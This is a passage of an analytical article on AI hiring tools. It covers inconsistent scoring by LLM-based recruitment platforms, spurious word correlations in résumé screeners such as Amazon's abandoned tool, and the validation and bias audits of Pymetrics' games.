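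Crystal still promotes its product for hiring. Its *Benefits of Pre-Employment Personality Testing* recommends tests such as DiSC for judging candidates' soft skills and "cultural fit", and the company offers recruiters one-click predictions of a candidate's DiSC type. It has also offered job seekers a "Job Fit" score. Crystal says the software reads a job description, predicts which behaviours the job requires, and compares them with the person's own. The software thus replaces a job analysis with requirements inferred from the advertisement alone.

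### Identical CVs, different scores

Humantic and Crystal gave the same answer when the auditors ran the same input twice in a row, but some newer tools built on large language models do not. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources*.

The group signed up for free trials as an employer and reused two of its own old job advertisements, for a legal officer and a technologist. It posted ten identical listings for each job. Two staff members wrote plain, truthful CVs, and each sent theirs unchanged to all ten listings for one of the jobs.

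Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist's. Scores also varied when the researchers submitted one CV ten times to a single listing. Manatal was more consistent. It gave eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match but scored the other two differently.

These ranges show how much chance affects a score, but they are not reliability coefficients, which also depend on how much real applicants differ from one another. If most applicants are several points apart, random variation of a point or so will rarely change their order. This variation matters most for people close to a cut-off. When the researchers told Talenteria to reject everyone who scored below 6, some copies of the legal officer's CV fell on each side of the line. The software also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist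 applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write a CV for each staff member from the job advertisement. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the human-written ones, although they contained placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Manatal gave the technologist's ChatGPT CV 55% on one submission and 78% on another. Comparing the ChatGPT and human-written CVs is a little unfair to the software. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the human-written CVs as "bare-bones", so the ChatGPT CVs may have covered more of the requirements. But the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities, which a recruiter would want to know.

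Scores from Talenteria's AI interviewer varied too. The staff members gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. But the interviewer made up different follow-up questions, to which they always replied that they would have to get back to it, and in some sessions it asked a question twice. Part of the variation may come from these differences between the interviews and not from how the software scored them.

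Manatal did not respond to the findings, though its website described its AI features as a beta version. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged "some variability" and pointed out that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It denied favouring AI-written CVs on purpose, but said that a CV tailored to the wording of an advertisement may score higher because it contains more matching terms. It also said that, since the test, it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, matched its scoring criteria more closely to each job description, and allowed recruiters to override the scores.

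The point about human reviewers is fair, and random variation is easier to fix in software than in people, since a program can score a CV ten times and report the average. But if the program rewards applicants for repeating the job advertisement, averaging would not correct that, and applicants can use ChatGPT to do the repeating in seconds.

The changes may well have improved the product, but Talenteria gave no figures showing that its scores are now more consistent or that they predict performance. It says it releases a new version about once a month. A predictive study takes many months at least, so the employer would be using different software by the time the study was finished. A consistency check is much quicker. Schellmann encourages employers to run small tests of their own before they buy, and they could also submit the same CV ten times after every update.

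## Résumé screeners and games trained on current employees

HireVue built its original models from recordings of people who already held the job. Some makers of résumé screeners and hiring games also train their tools on current employees. In *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes how this can work for résumés. An employer supplies its employees' résumés and data on their performance, such as sales figures. The program finds words that successful employees tended to use, then scores applicants' résumés on their wording.

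A program may learn something about performance if it compares good and poor performers in the same job. When it compares employees with outsiders, it learns what sets the employees apart, including whatever made recruiters choose them. Schellmann gave The Walrus the example of a firm that hires people from someone's old high school baseball team. Suppose 80% of the firm's accountants played baseball, whether they were good or bad at their jobs, compared with 20% of applicants. The word "baseball" on a résumé would then strongly predict whether someone works at the firm, but not whether they are good at accounting.

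### Words that predicted "success"

Schellmann collected real examples from lawyers and consultants who had evaluated résumé screeners, often because an employer wanted an outside opinion.

| Word on the résumé | How the screener used it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| "Thomas" | Predictor of success | Not named in her interviews |
| "Canada" | Predictor of success | John Scott, of the consulting firm APTMetrics |
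| "Africa" and "African-American" | Factors in the score | Ken Willner, an employment lawyer |
| "Baseball" and "softball" | Points added for baseball, deducted for softball | An employment lawyer, not named in her interviews |

Publishers Weekly's 2023 review of *The Algorithm* adds that the tool that favoured the name Thomas also favoured Elsie. In Pioneers of AI's *How AI is shaping the job market*, Schellmann said an employer had probably supplied the résumés of perhaps hundreds of successful employees, several of whom were called Thomas. She thinks baseball scored well because most of the employees were men.

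Scott found problems in all five screeners he examined, Schellmann told the news site Quartz, while Willner found problematic variables in about a quarter of his. Willner also told her that vendors never discovered the bias themselves. These tools may not be typical, since employers may be more likely to pay for an evaluation when something worries them. The examples also don't show how much each word affected the scores. If a screener uses thousands of words, deleting "Thomas" might hardly change its ranking. But if a screener has picked up meaningless words that look more businesslike than "Thomas", such as "coordinated", an evaluator could easily miss them.

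### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known case is an experimental screener at Amazon, which Dastin (2018) described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on the accounts of five anonymous insiders. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

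By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool was not treating men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

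Dastin's sources said the tool also often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and that its results were almost random. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the gendered terms it had found, but executives lost hope and disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

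In Publishers Weekly in November 2023, Schellmann said incorrectly that Amazon had trained the tool on its existing workforce, and she spoke as if it were still in use ("now the tool down-weights" the word "women"). Amazon had trained it on the résumés of applicants, whether or not they were hired, and had abandoned it more than six years earlier. Her broader point still holds, because the applicants were mostly men too.

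### Chance patterns and repeated hiring

A name like Thomas can get into a model by chance. The arithmetic is the same as for HireVue's many measurements. If a vendor tests 1,000 meaningless résumé words against the performance ratings of 200 employees, a 5% significance test will flag about 50, roughly half as signs of good work and half as signs of bad work. If the words occur independently of one another, a score that combines all 50 will correlate with those employees' ratings at about 0.75. That is far higher than the 0.42 for structured interviews, but the score's true validity is zero. With 50,000 terms, as at Amazon, the same test would flag about 2,500.

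Checking the score on new people reveals the mistake. In a second group of 200, only about one of the 50 words would pass the test again in the same direction, and the score's correlation with performance would fall to around zero.

However, this check does not remove patterns that come from past hiring, because the second group usually works for the same company. If the company has always favoured men who played baseball, both groups will include many of them, and a model that has learned to recognize the company's usual hires will pass. Biased supervisors' ratings cause the same problem. Schellmann told Pioneers of AI that performance reviews underrate women, people of colour and people with disabilities who perform as well as their colleagues. Testing the model on a new group rated in the same way would not reveal this bias.

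### Whether the link has to be causal

Schellmann's main criticism of data scientists on the Super Data Science Podcast was that they treat a correlation as meaningful without asking whether one thing causes the other. But causation is too strict a requirement for prediction. A good interview score doesn't cause good work, but it can predict good work because both depend on the person's abilities.

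Her criticism is stronger as a warning about which correlations employers should use. An employer can't lawfully mark applicants down for being African American, for example, even if the data show a correlation with performance ratings. Finding a causal link doesn't remove the risk of discrimination. Schellmann described a large US company that found people stayed longer if they had a friend at work. The link could well be causal, since a friend is a reason to stay. But Asian Americans were more likely to have a friend there and African Americans much less likely, so selecting on friendship would have favoured Asian American applicants over African American ones.

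A correlation may also fail when applicants differ from current employees, as HireVue's correlation could once candidates learned to smile. Applicants who discover that a screener gives higher scores for the word "executed" can all add it to their résumés without becoming better engineers. The ability to write good code is harder to fake if the employer tests it directly.

### Pymetrics and its games

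Pymetrics, a company founded in 2013, applied the same approach to games. Applicants played about 12 simple ones, adapted from psychological research. In one, meant to measure willingness to take risks, the player earns money with each pump of a virtual balloon and has to cash out before it bursts.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains how Pymetrics built its models. A job analyst asked the employer about the role and how it measured performance. Then 50 to 100 of the employer's high performers played the games. The software learned to distinguish their play from that of people in Pymetrics' database who were chosen to resemble likely applicants. Pymetrics recommended applicants who played like the high performers.

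Schellmann's first objection is that the employees may share a trait that has nothing to do with the job. If all 50 accountants who play the games are risk-takers, the model will favor risk-takers, just as a program trained on their photographs might favor brown hair. This is a serious problem because the software never compared good employees with bad ones, so its results can't show whether the poor performers were risk-takers too. Comparing employees with outsiders can't separate essential traits from accidental ones, though it can reveal essential traits that a study of employees alone would miss, because people who lack them may never have been hired or may have left.

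Pymetrics compared the traits that counted most in each model with the skills and abilities the job required, according to Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook, two of whom worked for the company. This should catch some absurd results, but it is weaker than deciding in advance what the job needs, because it is easy to justify either risk-taking or caution in a salesperson afterwards.

Schellmann also doubts that the balloon game measures risk-taking, or that people who are daring in a game are daring at work, where they have more to lose. Another game asked her to hit the space bar as fast as possible. She played it with Henry Claypool, who has a disability, and he asked what would happen to someone with a motor disability. That person's score would partly reflect hand movement rather than the mental trait the game was designed to measure.

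When Schellmann played the games again a few months later, they gave her a different personality strength. One person's results can't establish a test's reliability, and a small shift in scores can change someone's top strength. But any instability would matter a good deal to applicants. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for other applications over the next 330 days. Someone who played badly once would be judged on the same results by every Pymetrics customer they applied to in that period.

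### What Pymetrics and its auditors tested

Schellmann says she has not found a company that follows people hired with AI for years to see whether the predictions were right. Pymetrics said it did something close to this. Trindel and colleagues write that the company checked how well all its custom models predicted job success over time, and rebuilt them annually if the checks showed room for improvement. They give no validity coefficients, so readers can't tell how accurate the predictions were. Such checks also cover only people who were hired, and employers would have turned away many applicants with low scores.

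Harver, a hiring software company, bought Pymetrics in 2022 and still sells the games. Harver's *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments* advertises a 59% reduction in time to hire and a 98% completion rate, and says the company has validated the games for fairness, but it gives no figures on job performance.

In 2020, Wilson and colleagues, computer scientists at Northeastern University, audited Pymetrics' code. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the company saw the results, and some of its staff co-authored the paper. The auditors examined whether the company really checked its models against the four-fifths rule before using them, and concluded that it did. They did not investigate whether the games measured human abilities or whether those abilities were related to job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise.

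One of their tests shows how little a bias check reveals about how well a model predicts job performance. They fed the system manipulated employee data to see whether it would produce a biased model. Sometimes it found no acceptable model and stopped, and sometimes it used the false data to build a model that passed. They counted both results as successes in the audit, but an employer would have no reason to expect a model trained on false data to find good workers.

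Bommasani and colleagues later obtained records of about 4 million applications that Pymetrics had scored between 2018 and 2022 for 156 employers. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions they could test, though it did not show up in the overall averages. They did not measure validity either, but two of their findings are relevant to it. Forty-two models served more than one company, so the profile of a good employee was not always specific to the employer using it. And among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% every time, more than chance would produce. This could mean that the games measured something that matters in many jobs or that they repeated the same mistake about the same people, and only performance data could show which.

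Other research suggests that a game can predict performance. Ramos-Villagrasa and Fernández-del-Río (2023) gave 182 people a game designed to measure personality, along with a Big Five questionnaire. The game predicted adaptive performance, or how well people cope with change at work, and explained 10 percentage points more of the variance than the questionnaire alone. This result is useful, but it covers only one game, which was more like an ordinary video game than Pymetrics' games are.

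### A pilot that failed

Schellmann advises employers to pilot a tool before relying on it, and often cites the experience of Nathaniel Glasser, an employment lawyer in Washington. One of his clients tried games from a startup he has not named. In an interview excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Nathaniel Glasser Discusses How AI Hiring Tools Pose Risks to Workforce Equality*, Glasser said the tool had an adverse impact on women through several rounds of testing. The vendor changed the inputs, the traits and the algorithm, but the client was never confident that the problem was gone and chose another product.

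Schellmann stresses that this vendor is still in business and that nobody outside the company knows whether it has improved. Glasser, however, said he was "very confident" that the company had since solved the problem. He also said that AI hiring tools work in some circumstances and not in others.

The pilot served its purpose, but it tested selection rates, not how well the tool predicted job performance. Repeated adjustments also complicate validation. Each time a vendor changes the traits or the algorithm to reduce bias, it creates a new model, and evidence about how well the old one predicted performance may no longer apply.

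### The evidence she asks for

At a minimum, Schellmann wants vendors to publish their technical reports, which should explain how they built and tested their tools. She told Welcome to the Jungle that few are available, and that some of the studies in them used small samples of college students in their twenties. Their results may not hold for older applicants or people who didn't go to college. Publishing the reports would take vendors little effort and would let outside psychologists spot this kind of weakness, but it wouldn't replace studies that haven't been done.

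Schellmann most wants to run a long-term study, but no vendor has agreed to do it with her. An employer would assess applicants both with an AI tool and in the traditional way, hire people regardless of their scores, and follow them for years. The researchers could then see whether those with "green labels" did better than those with "red labels".

This is the ideal form of a predictive study, and it would show whether a given tool predicts performance in a given job. If low scorers work as well as high scorers, the tool doesn't predict performance. Comparing the AI scores with traditional assessments of the same people would also show which predicts better. Supervisors should not see the scores, since they might give high scorers more help or better ratings. The study would also need a measure of performance that doesn't depend entirely on supervisors' opinions.

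The study would need only about 200 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a validity coefficient of 0.2. But the employer would have to hire people whom its new software had rated poorly. If the tool's validity is 0.2, then on the assumptions used earlier for good hires, choosing 200 people from the top-scoring half would give about 113 good hires, compared with 100 if the employer ignored the scores. The study would therefore leave the employer with about 13 fewer good hires. If the tool doesn't work, the employer loses nothing by ignoring the scores, but it can't know beforehand whether the tool works.

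An employer can largely avoid this problem by hiring as usual while the software scores every applicant and nobody looks at the scores. Some low scorers will get jobs anyway. But the employer then pays for software it can't use for a year or more, when the main reason to buy it was to save time.

Vendors are reluctant for their own reasons. Schellmann says that many depend on venture capital and have to get products to market quickly, and that some might discover things they would rather not know. Their customers may not be pressing them for proof. Selinger cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives said they knew their tools screened out qualified candidates. Any method that picks 50 people from 1,000 applicants will reject many good ones, so that figure doesn't on its own show that the tools choose badly. But an employer who expects to lose good applicants anyway may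 not notice when a tool does choose badly.

Lawmakers could also require this evidence. In her book, Schellmann cites law professor Frank Pasquale's proposal that the EEOC test every AI hiring tool before vendors can sell it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. Selinger calls this bold but impractical. Vendors constantly update their models, so they would have to resubmit them at least once a year, and the government would need a large and expensive staff. A regulator also could have tested Pymetrics' games in advance, but not the custom models that would judge applicants, because Pymetrics built each one after an employer had signed up.

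Selinger's objection also applies to Schellmann's long-term study, as Talenteria's monthly releases show. But a vendor can keep an old version running and, after an update, score one set of applicants with both versions. Bommasani and colleagues had Pymetrics do something similar, scoring a sample of past applicants with 495 models it had built over several years. If the two versions' scores correlated at 0.95, and the differences between them were unrelated to performance, a validity of 0.30 for the old version would imply about 0.29 for the new one. If the scores differed a lot, the vendor would need a new study.
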